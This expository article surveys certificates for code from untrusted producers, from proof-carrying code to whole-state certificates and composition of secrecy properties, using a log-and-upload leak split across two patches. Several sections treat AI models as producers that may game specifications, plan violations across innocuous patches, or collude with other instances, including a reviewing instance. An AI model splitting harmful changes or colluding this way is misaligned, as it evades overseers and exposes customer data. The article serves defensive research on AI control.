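# Individually compliant code submissions that combine into a policy violation

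## Certificates for code from an untrusted producer

Developers build large programs out of many small changes. A developer edits a copy of the current code and submits the difference to the people who run the software, who decide whether to accept it. They usually check each change as it arrives, but two changes that are harmless separately can break the system's rules when combined. This is an old problem in software engineering. It becomes a security problem when the changes come from an AI model whose aims nobody can vouch for, and the recipient hopes to avoid having to trust the model by requiring a machine-checkable proof of safety with every change.

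The *producer* writes and submits code, and the *consumer* receives and runs it. One submitted change is a *patch*, also called a diff or, together with its discussion, a pull request. The *base* is the codebase before the patch. Merging applies the patch to the base, and the complete codebase that results is the *merged state*. Review takes place between submission and merge, when a person or a program examines the patch and accepts or rejects it. A human reviewer typically looks at the changed lines and a little of the code around them. If two producers start from the same copy of the base, the second patch to merge is applied to code that already contains the first.

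### Proof-carrying code

The idea of requiring a proof comes from operating systems research. The kernel, the core program with full access to the machine, works faster if applications can install small routines inside it, but a faulty routine can corrupt everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, a way for the kernel to accept such routines from untrusted producers.

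The consumer first publishes a *safety policy*, which states precisely what received code must never do. In Necula and Lee's system, the policy has three parts. A precondition lists the facts that the consumer guarantees whenever it calls the code. A verification-condition generator reads the code and computes a logical formula, the safety predicate; if this formula is true, the code cannot take any forbidden step. A set of axioms and inference rules defines what counts as a proof of the formula. The producer writes the code, finds a proof by any method, and sends both to the consumer. The consumer recomputes the safety predicate from the code it received, and a small program called the checker tests whether the proof establishes that predicate. If it does, the code can run with no further checks; otherwise, the consumer discards both the code and the proof.

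Their small worked example shows where the force of this lies. A kernel keeps a table in which each user process has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that reads both words of its own entry, and that writes the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in a register, r0, so the data word sits at r0 + 8. Leaving out a condition on valid register values, the precondition is:

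readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (contents(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. Every load adds the requirement that its address be readable, every store adds the requirement that its address be writable, and every branch splits the formula into two cases. The safety predicate of the whole program is then "for all register values and all states of memory, the precondition implies the collected requirements". For a seven-instruction program that tests the tag and increments the data word only if the tag permits it, the requirements follow from the precondition, and the paper's prover found the proof automatically. If the producer leaves out the test, the predicate requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag. This does not follow from the precondition, so the producer has no proof to send.

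The scheme relies on checking a proof being much easier than finding one, which no algorithm can do for every program. For four network packet filters (routines that pick out the packets an application wants), Necula and Lee's prover, which they call a toy, took some 5 to 10 seconds per proof when it required no human help. Their checker, about five pages of C, took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and each proof needs checking only once. A producer who can't find a proof can add run-time tests to the code until the proof becomes simple. The general word for the evidence is *certificate*, and Albert, Arenas and colleagues (2010), in *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, also describe its benefit as reducing the consumer's task from proving to checking.

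An attacker who alters the code will probably change its safety predicate, so the old proof will no longer fit. In the rare case where the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature does not provide this protection, because it establishes where the code came from, and an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one. *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula's later, fuller account, adds that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. This weakness of signatures is even clearer with an AI producer, since proof that a patch came from a particular model does not reassure someone who distrusts that model.

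### What the consumer still has to trust

According to Necula, the consumer must trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the policy. Together these form the *trusted base*, which is everything that could be wrong without the check detecting it. The soundness of the policy involves more than it seems to.

Necula and Lee model the machine as an idealised processor that stops at any forbidden memory access, and they prove that code with a valid safety proof never triggers such a stop. They sensibly leave out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts, because a complete description would be too complex to trust. A proof about this model therefore doesn't cover, for example, information that leaks through how long an operation takes. The theorem also holds only for runs that start in a state satisfying the precondition, which the consumer must ensure. This is a modest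 task for a kernel calling one routine, but a much larger one in a codebase where other patches keep changing the surrounding code.

A valid certificate does not establish that the specification is the right one, as Gabbay (2026) notes. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* extends the use of certificates from code to the actions of AI agents, such as approving an invoice. The same limit applies to the packet filters, whose policy concerns memory and termination. For example, a filter that discards every packet satisfies that policy.

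The trusted base excludes the producer, its compiler, its theorem prover and the channel that carried the code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) makes the same division for compilers that emit proofs, where verifying the consumer's checker is enough. The producer's motives are also outside the trusted base, because the checker takes only code and a proof as input, and bad faith does not make a proof invalid.

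### AI models as producers

Certificates attracted people who worry about AI because checking one does not depend on the producer's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued that humans should require proofs from AI systems because anyone can validate a proof, whether or not the system's aims match those of the people it works for. In their proposal, humans would control the specification, with AI help, and machines would write the code and the proofs. They conceded that the AI of the time could not yet do all of this.

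A working example existed by November 2026. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a "verification farm" in which AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, write every specification, proof and line of code. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but no human reviews the code or proofs. After the specifications are reviewed, the environment is set up to block the agents implementing them from changing them. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines in Rust and Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every theorem. The specifications for human review come to about 5,100 lines.

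The agents built a family of checkers. Much security analysis relies on solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of constraints. Anyone can inspect a solution that a solver finds, but there is nothing to inspect when it reports that none exists, which may mean that no attack exists. Solvers have had bugs that produce this answer wrongly, so the farm accepts it only with a certificate that a verified checker approves. All 3,726 solver queries in Philipp's main test passed. The test set consists of the three Rust checkers and 17 small examples of the project's own, so the result is evidence that the method can work but rather weak evidence about other people's software.

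The threat model fits this subject closely. Philipp assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective, for instance by weakening a specification until it is trivial or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Each product therefore comes with a list of everything that must still be trusted, including the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the front end of the Rust verifier, the code that prints the verdict, and a set of parsers that no human has read. Philipp defends the parsers by arguing that each has either a second implementation or systematic testing with planted errors. In a trial with seeded defects, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary tools around them had six gaps, which have since been repaired. One component needed six independent reviews before Philipp froze its specification. Four of them found faults, although the component had reported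 full success every time.

One of Philipp's findings applies directly to sequences of patches. A solver called Sundance misread the structure of its input and produced a valid proof about the misread problem. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof, although it did not apply to the actual input. Philipp concludes that a checker must tie each certificate to the input as the checker's own parser reads it. Patches raise the same difficulty, because a certificate computed against an earlier base may be a valid proof about a version of the codebase that is no longer in use.

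The other finding is a thought experiment about one of the farm's checkers, whose specification requires only that whatever it accepts be correct. A checker that also copied its input to an extra output channel would meet that specification, and only a person reading the specification could notice that it omits confidentiality. The clear remedy is to add the missing requirement. The remedy is less clear when the policy does mention confidentiality and every patch respects it, but the data still leaks.

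### The log-and-upload example

A hypothetical company runs an online service that holds customer records. Its policy is that these records never leave the service. The service keeps a diagnostic log, a file on its own disk with timings and error codes, which engineers read when something goes wrong.

Patch 1 adds the relevant customer record to the diagnostic log whenever a request fails, so that engineers can reproduce the fault. Patch 2 sends that log to an outside technical support vendor every night. A competent engineer might propose either patch as routine work.

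| Codebase | What the log holds | Where the log goes | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Timings, error codes | Stays on the service's disk | Holds |
| Base with patch 1 | Timings, error codes, customer records | Stays on the service's disk | Holds |
| Base with patch 2 | Timings, error codes | Outside vendor | Holds |
| Base with both | Timings, error codes, customer records | Outside vendor | Broken |

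A producer could supply an honest, valid certificate for the second row and another for the third. The consumer would be wrong to infer from these that the combination in the fourth row also complies. If B is the base and P is the policy, P(B + 1) and P(B + 2) are true, but P(B + 1 + 2) is false.

It is hard to blame either patch alone for the leak. Whichever merges second completes it, but that patch's reviewer may see little evidence of this, because neither diff shows both a customer record and a network connection. If patch 2 merged last spring, the reviewer of patch 1 today sees a line that writes to a local file. If patch 1 merged first, the reviewer of patch 2 sees a routine upload of something called a diagnostic log.

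Proof-carrying code in its original form would stop this if the consumer computes the safety predicate from the complete merged state and the policy covers the flow of data through files. With patch 1 already in the base, the predicate for patch 2 would be false, so no proof of it could exist. The violation can get through when the certificate covers something smaller or older than what the consumer will run, such as the patch alone, or the patch on the assumption that logs contain nothing sensitive.

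### Accident, plan and collusion

The case in the fourth row of the table can arise in three ways. It may happen by *accident*, when two producers, unaware of each other's work, each write a patch to solve a separate problem. A *single producer* may plan the result and submit both patches, perhaps weeks apart, each with a plausible reason. Or *several producers* may act together, one supplying patch 1 and another patch 2. This last case is collusion when the producers are instances of AI models pursuing a goal their operator has not authorised.

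The merged code can be identical in all three cases, so a check of the merged state works equally well against each, and the consumer can refuse a merge without determining anyone's intentions. Philipp similarly says that the data on faulty work from the farm's agents do not separate honest error from gaming, and that the threat model covers both.

A low rate of past failures is more reassuring if violations happen only by accident. In that case, a team that has merged ten thousand patches with two such failures has learned something about its risk. But a producer planning a violation would choose combinations that the checks miss, so a low rate of past accidents is poor evidence about the next patch. If one producer plans the violation alone, anyone who examines all of its patches together can see both halves. Collusion spreads the halves over different names, and the problem is worse if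 the reviewer is another instance of the same model and takes part.

The consumer also cannot tell the cause from the code. Evidence about the cause is in what each producer had read before writing its patch, what reasons it gave, and whether the producers exchanged messages.

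## What a certificate can be about

A producer who attaches a compliance certificate to a patch may mean any of four things by "compliant". In the table, S(0) is the initial codebase and S(i) is the merged state after patch i, so S(i − 1) is the base of patch i.

| Claim | In symbols | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| The changed lines break no rule | R(patch i) | The diff |
| The module meets its contract | A ⇒ G | One module, which guarantees G if its surroundings meet the assumptions A |
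| The merged state is no worse than the base, or worse by at most a set amount d | m(S(i)) ≤ m(S(i − 1)) + d | Two versions of the codebase, compared by some measure m |
| The merged state satisfies the policy | P(S(i)) | The complete codebase |

A *local certificate* covers the diff or one module, and a *whole-state certificate* covers the complete merged state.

### The log-and-upload example under each claim

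A rule about changed lines might forbid any added line that sends a customer record over the network. Suppose patch 1 adds a line that writes a customer record to a local file, and patch 2 adds a line that sends that file without mentioning customers. Both patches pass in either order, but together they leak the record. Checking only changed lines takes little computation and catches a line that is bad in itself, such as one containing a password. But it misses how a changed line affects code that the patch leaves alone. If patch 2 is merged first, for example, patch 1 changes what patch 2's code sends without editing that code.

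*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) gives a compact example of this effect in Lean, a proof assistant. A function clamp(lo, hi, x) restricts x to the range from lo to hi by computing max(lo, min(hi, x)). A patch changes this to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but clamp(5, 0, 7) changes from 5 to 0. The diff shows one changed line, and every proof in the file still compiles, but five theorems are now about a different function. Two of them never mention clamp because they depend on it through another definition.

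The tool stores each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the approved statement and of every definition it depends on. If one of those definitions changes, the tool sends the decision back to the reviewer. Across 229 pairs of consecutive revisions of Lean's mathematics library, it sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated decisions. Every alternative that compared text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many decisions.

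Contracts do somewhat better because they record what a module needs from its surroundings. The uploader's contract could be that it sends out no customer records, provided the diagnostic log contains none. The logger's contract could be that it writes only to the service's own disk. Both contracts hold after both patches, so both certificates are valid, but the uploader still sends out customer records because nobody is responsible for keeping them out of the log. A consumer could check at every merge that each module's assumptions follow from what the other modules guarantee, but the result would be a claim about the whole codebase.

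*Security Policies as Membranes in Systems for Global Computing* presents a formal model of sites that receive code from elsewhere. In the simpler version, a site checks only the incoming code against its policy. A revised rule also takes account of the code already at the site. If the site trusts the sender, it adds the incoming code's declared behaviour to that of the resident code and compares the sum with the policy. Otherwise, it must analyse the incoming and resident code together.

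For the relative claim, let m be the number of routes by which a customer record can reach the outside. It is zero for the base and stays zero after patch 1. Merging patch 2 then raises it to one, so a "no worse" rule blocks the leak if the comparison uses the base that already contains patch 1. If the consumer compares each patch with the original codebase, both pass. The choice of measure matters just as much, because a count of warnings from a scanner that reads one file at a time might not change. And if the base already has one leak, a patch that closes it and opens another passes, because m is still one.

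The whole-state claim blocks the leak as the original form of proof-carrying code would, because whichever patch comes second has no valid certificate.

Claims about the whole state also make it easy to combine requirements. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), a work on network configuration, notes that access control lists which are secure individually can open a breach in combination, so its method tests every security requirement on the complete network policy. If each of k requirements holds for that policy, all k hold together, so people can write the requirements independently. The same is not true of combining code, because parts that each meet a requirement may not meet it together.

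### Why certifying every merged state is enough

Requiring a whole-state certificate for every patch gives the consumer a strong guarantee. Suppose that S(0) satisfies the policy P, and that the consumer merges patch i only after the checker has accepted a certificate for P(S(i)). Then S(n) satisfies P for every n, whatever the patches contain and whoever wrote them.

The proof is by induction on the number of patches. Before any merge, the system is in S(0), which satisfies P by assumption. Suppose S(n − 1) satisfies P. The system reaches S(n) only if the consumer merges patch n, which it does only if the checker has accepted a certificate for P(S(n)). A sound checker accepts certificates only for true claims, so S(n) satisfies P.

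The second half of this proof never uses the supposition about S(n − 1), because each certificate proves from scratch that its own merged state complies. The result holds even for policies that do not compose, because the consumer never infers anything about the whole from facts about the parts. In the example, the decision depends only on P(B + 1 + 2), whether or not P(B + 1) and P(B + 2) are true.

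A conditional certificate does use the supposition, and is easier to produce. It establishes only that *if* the base satisfies P, the merged state does too, so the producer can concentrate on what the patch can affect. The conclusion is the same as long as every certificate is sound. But if the checker wrongly accepts patch 40, every later conditional certificate starts from a false assumption and may be worthless. With whole-state certificates, the checker tests the complete code again at patch 41, which may well expose the earlier mistake.

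Computer security has used this form of induction since the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model, which many military prototypes drew on, assigns secrecy levels to users and documents. Its "no write down" rule lets someone who is reading one document write to another only if the second is at least as secret. Under its Basic Security Theorem, as given in lecture slides from Portland State University (2008), if every transition follows the rules, then every state the system reaches from a secure state is secure. A state here is the momentary condition of a running system, while elsewhere in this section it is a version of the codebase, but the same reasoning applies.

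A recent version concerns AI agents that act through tools. In the scheme of Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent attaches a proof to each tool call, and a gatekeeper program called the Airlock executes the call only if the proof is correct. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. With C for the agreed constraints, the proof must establish

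for every s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

for every compliant state s that fits what the agent can see. It must also show that D admits at least one s′. Without this second condition, a call that the model did not cover at all would pass trivially. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C then holds at every instant, for any sequence of calls by any agent, including a hostile one.

The running example is a travel agent with a total budget of 2,000 euros. Every payment needs a proof that the running total, including possible fees, stays within the budget. Splitting the spending into many small payments therefore doesn't help, though it would easily get around a limit on each payment. Whole-state certificates treat a plan split across many patches in the same way.

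### The premises and the objections to them

The guarantee depends on its premises. Ciliberto and colleagues list seven for their system, and none concerns the agent's intentions. A guarantee for a codebase needs close counterparts to these premises. The premise that the codebase starts out compliant is perhaps the least troublesome, because the consumer can require a certificate for S(0) before accepting any patches. The other premises deserve more suspicion.

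**The policy expresses the harm.** McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) argues that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest solely on the notion of a secure state. His counterexample to Bell and LaPadula, System Z, lowers every user and every document to the lowest secrecy level whenever anyone requests access to anything (Open Measure, *System Z (Dictionary Entry)*). Each state is formally secure because nobody can read a document above their own level, but the system no longer protects any secrets. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* concludes that the theorem is no evidence for the model, since one can prove it for models that are obviously insecure.

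Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that a recent critic had made errors of reasoning and had confused a scientific model, an abstraction for studying a problem, with a foundational one. System Z is a fair warning about policies, whoever was right about the nature of models. Suppose that the log-and-upload policy relies on labels in the code, and a patch relabels customer records as diagnostic data. Nothing labeled "customer record" would then leave the service in any merged state, though the records themselves still could. The consumer can prevent the producer from changing the labels, or include history in the policy so that whatever was once a customer record remains one. Ciliberto and colleagues take the second approach to constraints on the past, making the relevant history part of the state.

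The danger grows when AI models write the formal policy as well. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent using GPT-5.2, since superseded, translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. The translations compiled in 87.2% of cases but were faithful to the original in only 57.7%. The rates may differ for software policies, but no checker can catch a policy that compiles and means something other than what was intended.

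**The checker is sound.** Philipp found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, though people often take soundness for granted because checkers are small. One of them, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution. Verus, which verified the project's Rust code, had three known bugs, each of which lets it approve a false statement without any suspicious shortcut in the code. A checker can also reach the correct verdict but report the wrong one. When a test deliberately swapped the exit calls in an early version of one verified checker, the checker still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

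Philipp's main defence is a second checker, written by separate agents and verified with different tools, so that an error in one checker shows up as a disagreement between the two. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and may overlook the same errors.

**The certificate needs to cover everything deployed.** A proof about a repository does not automatically extend to the settings, libraries and other services that run with it. The destination of the nightly upload may well be set in a file that another team keeps in another repository, and a certificate for the main repository would then not cover where the data goes. It would also miss a setting stored elsewhere that turns on previously unused code.

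ProofPatch handles part of this with an environment identity, which is a fingerprint of the Lean version, the exact version of every outside package, and the project's own imported modules. If any of these changes, every approval on the file goes back for review. This is safe, but a routine upgrade invalidates work that was probably still good. Ciliberto and colleagues face a harder version of the problem because their models must also include changes that the agent does not cause, such as prices moving or hotels cancelling while a call is running. If a model omits such a change, a correct proof can be useless.

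**The consumer merges exactly the state that the checker approved.** Other patches may merge while the checker runs, so a valid certificate can describe an outdated version of the codebase. The simplest fix is to tie each certificate to one exact version. Philipp's repository now rejects any change to a checker without a validation report for that exact commit. Ciliberto and colleagues allow some delay instead. The agent may prove that its call will still be safe after up to n of the Airlock's own routine steps, and the Airlock discards the request if more than n have passed or if another call has run in between. This is more convenient, but the proof is harder to find because it has to cover more possible states.

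A certificate assumes that nothing changes the system outside the merge process. But engineers log in to live machines to repair faults, and administrators alter databases by hand, leaving the system in states that no certificate covers. The problem is worse if the producer itself has this access, as an AI model with a command line on the production server would. Ciliberto and colleagues show why one can't simply add such behaviour to the model of the system. A model that allows for everything an agent might do directly may include a violation during every call, and then the gatekeeper can approve nothing. They instead put the agent in a sandbox with no credentials and no route to the protected system except through the Airlock. The equivalent for a codebase is to make accepted merges the only way into production, even in emergencies. Operations staff may resist this for understandable reasons.

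If the system ever reaches a state that violates P, at least one of these premises was false. While they all hold, a producer who could not get a harmful change through as one large patch cannot get it through as twenty small ones, because the merged state that completes the harm has no certificate. When splitting does work, it is usually because the certificate covers less than the merged state, so the consumer is relying on local claims without noticing. A policy that omits the harm is different, since it would also let the harm through in a single patch, although splitting might still make it harder for a human reviewer to spot.

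### The price of whole-state certificates

Few consumers could get whole-state certificates at present, even if they demanded them. A proof about a complete system needs a precise meaning for everything in it, including old code in several languages and outside services whose source nobody can inspect. It also needs a precise policy. "Customer records never leave the service" is not precise enough, because it leaves open what counts as a record and whether an average over ten customers is one.

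Producing the proof also takes work. Philipp's agents needed their 132,000 lines for checkers whose tasks have unusually clean mathematical definitions, though checking the whole collection took only about 22 minutes on a laptop. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the effort that formal methods have historically required, and the consumer may not mind how hard a proof is to find, since the producer has to find it. That seems plausible for the labour of proving, but less convincing for the policy, which somebody on the consumer's side still has to get right.

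The producer also cannot always save work by proving things only about the difference between two versions. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) gives the example of a program that sets y to 1 if x is positive and to 2 otherwise. One version first sets x to y, and another first sets x to z. The two versions may now take different branches, so an analysis must consider every combination. Two versions with one such branch have four combinations, and with ten branches in a row they can have 4^10, or about a million. The paper's method analyzes the versions piece by piece where it can prove that they all take the same path, and otherwise uses a more conservative rule that treats them together.

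Automatic analyses limit the work involved by approximating. A *sound* analysis covers every behaviour the program can have, but it may also include some that never occur, and so reject compliant code. Albert and colleagues give a tiny program with two rules, one of which returns 1.0 and the other 1. Their analysis tracks only the type of the result, so it merges the two answers into "a real number". That is enough to satisfy a policy that requires a real number, but not one that requires an integer. If the surrounding code ensures that only the rule returning 1 ever runs, the program satisfies the stricter policy, but the consumer still rejects it because the analysis doesn't track which rule runs.

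A careful version of patch 2 would have a similar problem. Suppose it removes every line with a customer record before uploading the log, so the policy holds. An analysis that labels whole files, and has marked the log as possibly containing records, will still reject the patch. The producer can get it accepted by writing timings and records to separate files from the start, which may be better engineering but is extra work to satisfy a tool.

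According to Philipp, a wrongly rejected certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". The loss of coverage can be small. With the answer-set solver clingo in its default configuration, 3,521 of 3,530 runs gave proofs that both checkers accepted. But the agents had developed the proof format on the same kinds of problem. Results on ordinary code would probably be worse, and a team whose good patches keep being rejected will be tempted to add exceptions or settle for a weaker claim.

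### Drift under relative rules

Relative rules are the natural compromise. The consumer measures the codebase before and after the patch and accepts the patch if the second result is not much worse. The rule usually needs some tolerance because measurements such as response times vary between runs.

Suppose that the company's service answers requests in 100 milliseconds and its policy sets a ceiling of 200. Each patch needs a certificate that it makes the service no more than 1% slower than the patch's base. After n patches, the response time can be as high as 100 × 1.01^n milliseconds. After 69 patches it can be 198.7 milliseconds, which is still within the policy. The seventieth can raise it to about 200.7, which violates the policy even though every certificate was valid and compared the right two versions.

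A smaller allowance only delays this. At 0.1% per patch, doubling takes 694 patches, or about two weeks for a team that merges fifty a day. Accidental drift is usually smaller, because some patches make the code faster and offset the others, but a producer that wants the drift can use the full allowance in every patch.

The problem disappears when the allowance is zero, at least for quantities that the consumer can measure exactly. If m never rises from one merged state to the next, it never exceeds its value in S(0). When that value is zero, as with the number of routes by which records can leave, a "no worse" rule against the current base gives the same protection as the policy itself.

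For noisy quantities, the better remedy is to compare each version with a fixed standard instead of its immediate predecessor. A lock in ProofPatch compares every later version of a theorem with the one the reviewer locked, so a long series of patches cannot move it further than a single patch could. The company can similarly require a certificate that the merged service answers within 200 milliseconds, which is a claim about the whole state and falls under the induction. The seventieth patch then fails. Its author will complain, with some justification, that the other 69 used up the allowance. The company may also want to keep the 1% rule as an early warning.

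## Which policies survive composition

Whole-state certificates take a lot of work to produce, so a consumer would rather build one from certificates about the parts. Whether the parts' certificates are enough to certify the whole depends on the kind of policy.

### Policies about single runs

A *trace* is the sequence of states or events in one run of a program. In Alpern and Schneider's framework, on which much of this theory builds, a property is a set of traces. A system is the set of all traces it can produce, and it has a property if all of those traces are in the property's set.

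A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and nothing later can undo it. For example, "the service never uploads a customer record" is violated as soon as one record is uploaded. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". No finite beginning of a trace can violate this, since the answer may still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

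Unconditional certificates for such properties combine easily. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines a sequence of events as a trace of the combined system exactly when each component's part of the sequence is a trace of that component. Connecting two components may therefore prevent some of their behaviour, but it can't give either one new behaviour. Suppose component 1 satisfies P1 and component 2 satisfies P2, whatever their surroundings do. In any trace of the combined system, the events of component 1 still satisfy P1 and those of component 2 still satisfy P2, so the consumer only has to check that P1 and P2 together imply the policy.

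Conditional certificates need more care because their conditions can be circular. Suppose each of two components sends no malformed message as long as it has received none. Neither can be the first to send one, so neither ever does. The same argument fails for liveness. If each component guarantees that it will eventually send a message if it eventually receives one, both can wait forever without making either certificate false. Abadi and Lamport's composition principle deals with conditional specifications like these, which let a component do anything once its surroundings violate the stated restrictions on its input.

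The log-and-upload policy is a safety property if the consumer can recognise a customer record wherever it appears. The leak is consistent with the proof above because the uploader's certificate was conditional on the log's contents.

### Why one run cannot refute noninterference

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, it might read a secret number and publish 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. The number itself stays inside, but an observer learns its sign. *Noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced, rules this out by requiring that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, write it as

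for all runs r, r′ of the program: L₀(r) = L₀(r′) ⇒ L₁(r) = L₁(r′)

where L₀ is the public part of the state at the start of a run and L₁ is the public part at the end. Two runs that look the same from outside at the start must look the same at the end.

Suppose an auditor sees one run in which the secret was 5 and the program published 1. A harmless program that always publishes 1 could have produced the same run. To show that the secret affected the output, the auditor needs a second run with the same public input but a secret of −3 and an output of 0. This matches the formula, which any program with only one run satisfies trivially.

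Noninterference is therefore a condition on the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition a *hyperproperty*. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces represents one acceptable system. A limit on average response time over all runs is another example, since one slow run doesn't show that the average is too high. Noninterference is one of the simpler hyperproperties because two runs are always enough to show a violation.

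### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret together

Let s be a secret bit and k a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of s. Component A publishes a = s ⊕ k, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Component B publishes b = k.

| s | k | A publishes a = s ⊕ k | B publishes b = k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
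| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Take A's output alone. If s = 0, then a equals k, so it is 1 with probability ½. If s = 1, then a is the opposite of k, so it is again 1 with probability ½. The distribution of a is the same for both secrets, and someone who sees only a learns nothing about s. B's output alone is k, which does not depend on s. But someone who sees both can compute

a ⊕ b = s ⊕ k ⊕ k = s

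and recovers the secret every time.

Limiting how much each component may leak would not help, because each leaks zero bits while the pair leaks the whole secret. Checking every pair of components would not be enough either. If j and k are independent random bits, three components could publish j, k and s ⊕ j ⊕ k respectively. Any two of these outputs are independent of s, but all three together reveal it.

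The leak comes from the bit k that A and B share. If B published a separate random bit, all four combinations of a and b would be equally likely for either secret, so the pair would reveal nothing. The certificate for A depends on k being random and unknown to the observer. This holds for A by itself, but not once B publishes k.

A stricter certificate would have to hold for each fixed value of the key k. A could not obtain one, because with k fixed, changing the secret s changes a. Requiring such a certificate would prevent the leak, but it would also rule out publishing encrypted data, since the encrypted text depends on the secret. A consumer who wants to allow encryption has to accept a weaker requirement for A and keep track of every other component that can read the key.

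### McCullough's example

Strict noninterference also rejects some programs whose unpredictable behaviour makes them secure. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives the example of a program that picks an arbitrary integer y, adds it to a secret h and publishes the sum. Two runs with the same public input can publish different numbers, so the program fails the strict test. But any secret could have led to any published number, so an observer learns nothing certain about h.

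This program satisfies McCullough's *generalised noninterference*, a property from the 1980s. It requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Anything an outsider observes is therefore compatible with every possible secret input. Researchers call the property *possibilistic* because it depends on which runs are possible, regardless of how probable they are.

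McCullough found that two systems can each satisfy this requirement but break it once connected. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) retells the example. Component 1 answers each secret message it receives with a secret output. It can also receive a public "cancel" command, which it later passes on. If it has no secret message waiting at that moment, it may also publish the words "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. Component 2 behaves the same way but doesn't pass the command on. Each component satisfies generalised noninterference by itself, because the absence of the optional words proves nothing and their presence may only mean that the component has finished answering its messages.

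McCullough then connects the two in a loop. The secret outputs of component 1 and the cancel command go to component 2, and the secret outputs of component 2 go back to component 1. A single secret message now circulates forever. Assuming transfers take no time, the message is always inside one of the components when the cancel command comes through, so that component has something to cancel. An observer who sees both components publish "nothing to cancel" therefore knows that no secret message ever entered the system.

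McLean shows that the loop can create a leak even when neither component leaks alone. He assumes that each component publishes the words half the time when nothing is waiting, and that each is so fast that it never has a message waiting when it runs by itself. In the loop, both publish the words in 25% of cases if there is no secret message, and never if there is one. A malicious program on the secret side can therefore signal by submitting or withholding a message. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the probabilities he lists give 0.16. The channel is slow, but it can carry any secret with enough repetitions.

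### Why the general theory of composition does not apply

Abadi and Lamport's principle handles only properties of traces, so it does not settle which combinations are safe for every policy. McLean proved that possibilistic secrecy is not a property of traces. Let P be the requirement that every public behaviour be compatible with every secret behaviour. A system that can produce every conceivable trace satisfies P. Keeping only the traces in which each secret input reappears as the next public output gives a subset of that system that reveals every secret input. This subset violates P, but if P were a set of traces, every subset of a system satisfying P would satisfy it too.

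McLean's alternative builds on a form that the secrecy requirements share. Under each requirement, if two traces of a system are possible, a third trace assembled from pieces of them must be possible too. He calls the functions that assemble the third trace *selective interleaving functions*. For generalised noninterference, the third trace has the secret inputs of one trace and everything public from the other, while its secret outputs may differ from those in either. This form let him study many requirements at once to find which ways of connecting systems preserve them.

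The table compares four requirements for the case where both components satisfy the same one. In a one-way connection, the first component feeds the second and receives nothing back.

| Requirement | What must be possible | One-way connection | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret behaviour together with any public behaviour | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Any run with all its secret events deleted | Survives | Survives |
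| Generalised noninterference | Any secret inputs together with any public behaviour | Survives | Can fail |
| Generalised noninference | Any public behaviour with no secret inputs at all | Can fail | Can fail |

Feedback causes trouble because the third trace has to exist in the connected system. In a one-way connection, the second component only has to accept what the first sends, but in a loop the first must also accept the reply, the second must accept the answer to that reply, and so on without end. McLean notes that for any chosen moment there may be two traces that fit together up to that moment, yet no two that fit together forever. McCullough's loop fails in this way.

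The first entry in the last row corrects McLean's original claim that generalised noninference survives one-way connections. Zakinthinos and Lee attribute the mistake to an assumption about which traces the functions apply to, and note that McLean corrected it in 1996. A consumer who relies on a composition theorem would do well to ask for a machine-checked proof of the theorem too.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback. They also proved that one method of connecting systems preserves it even with feedback. Feedback therefore does not always break noninterference, but the consumer has to control how the components are joined as well as what each one does.

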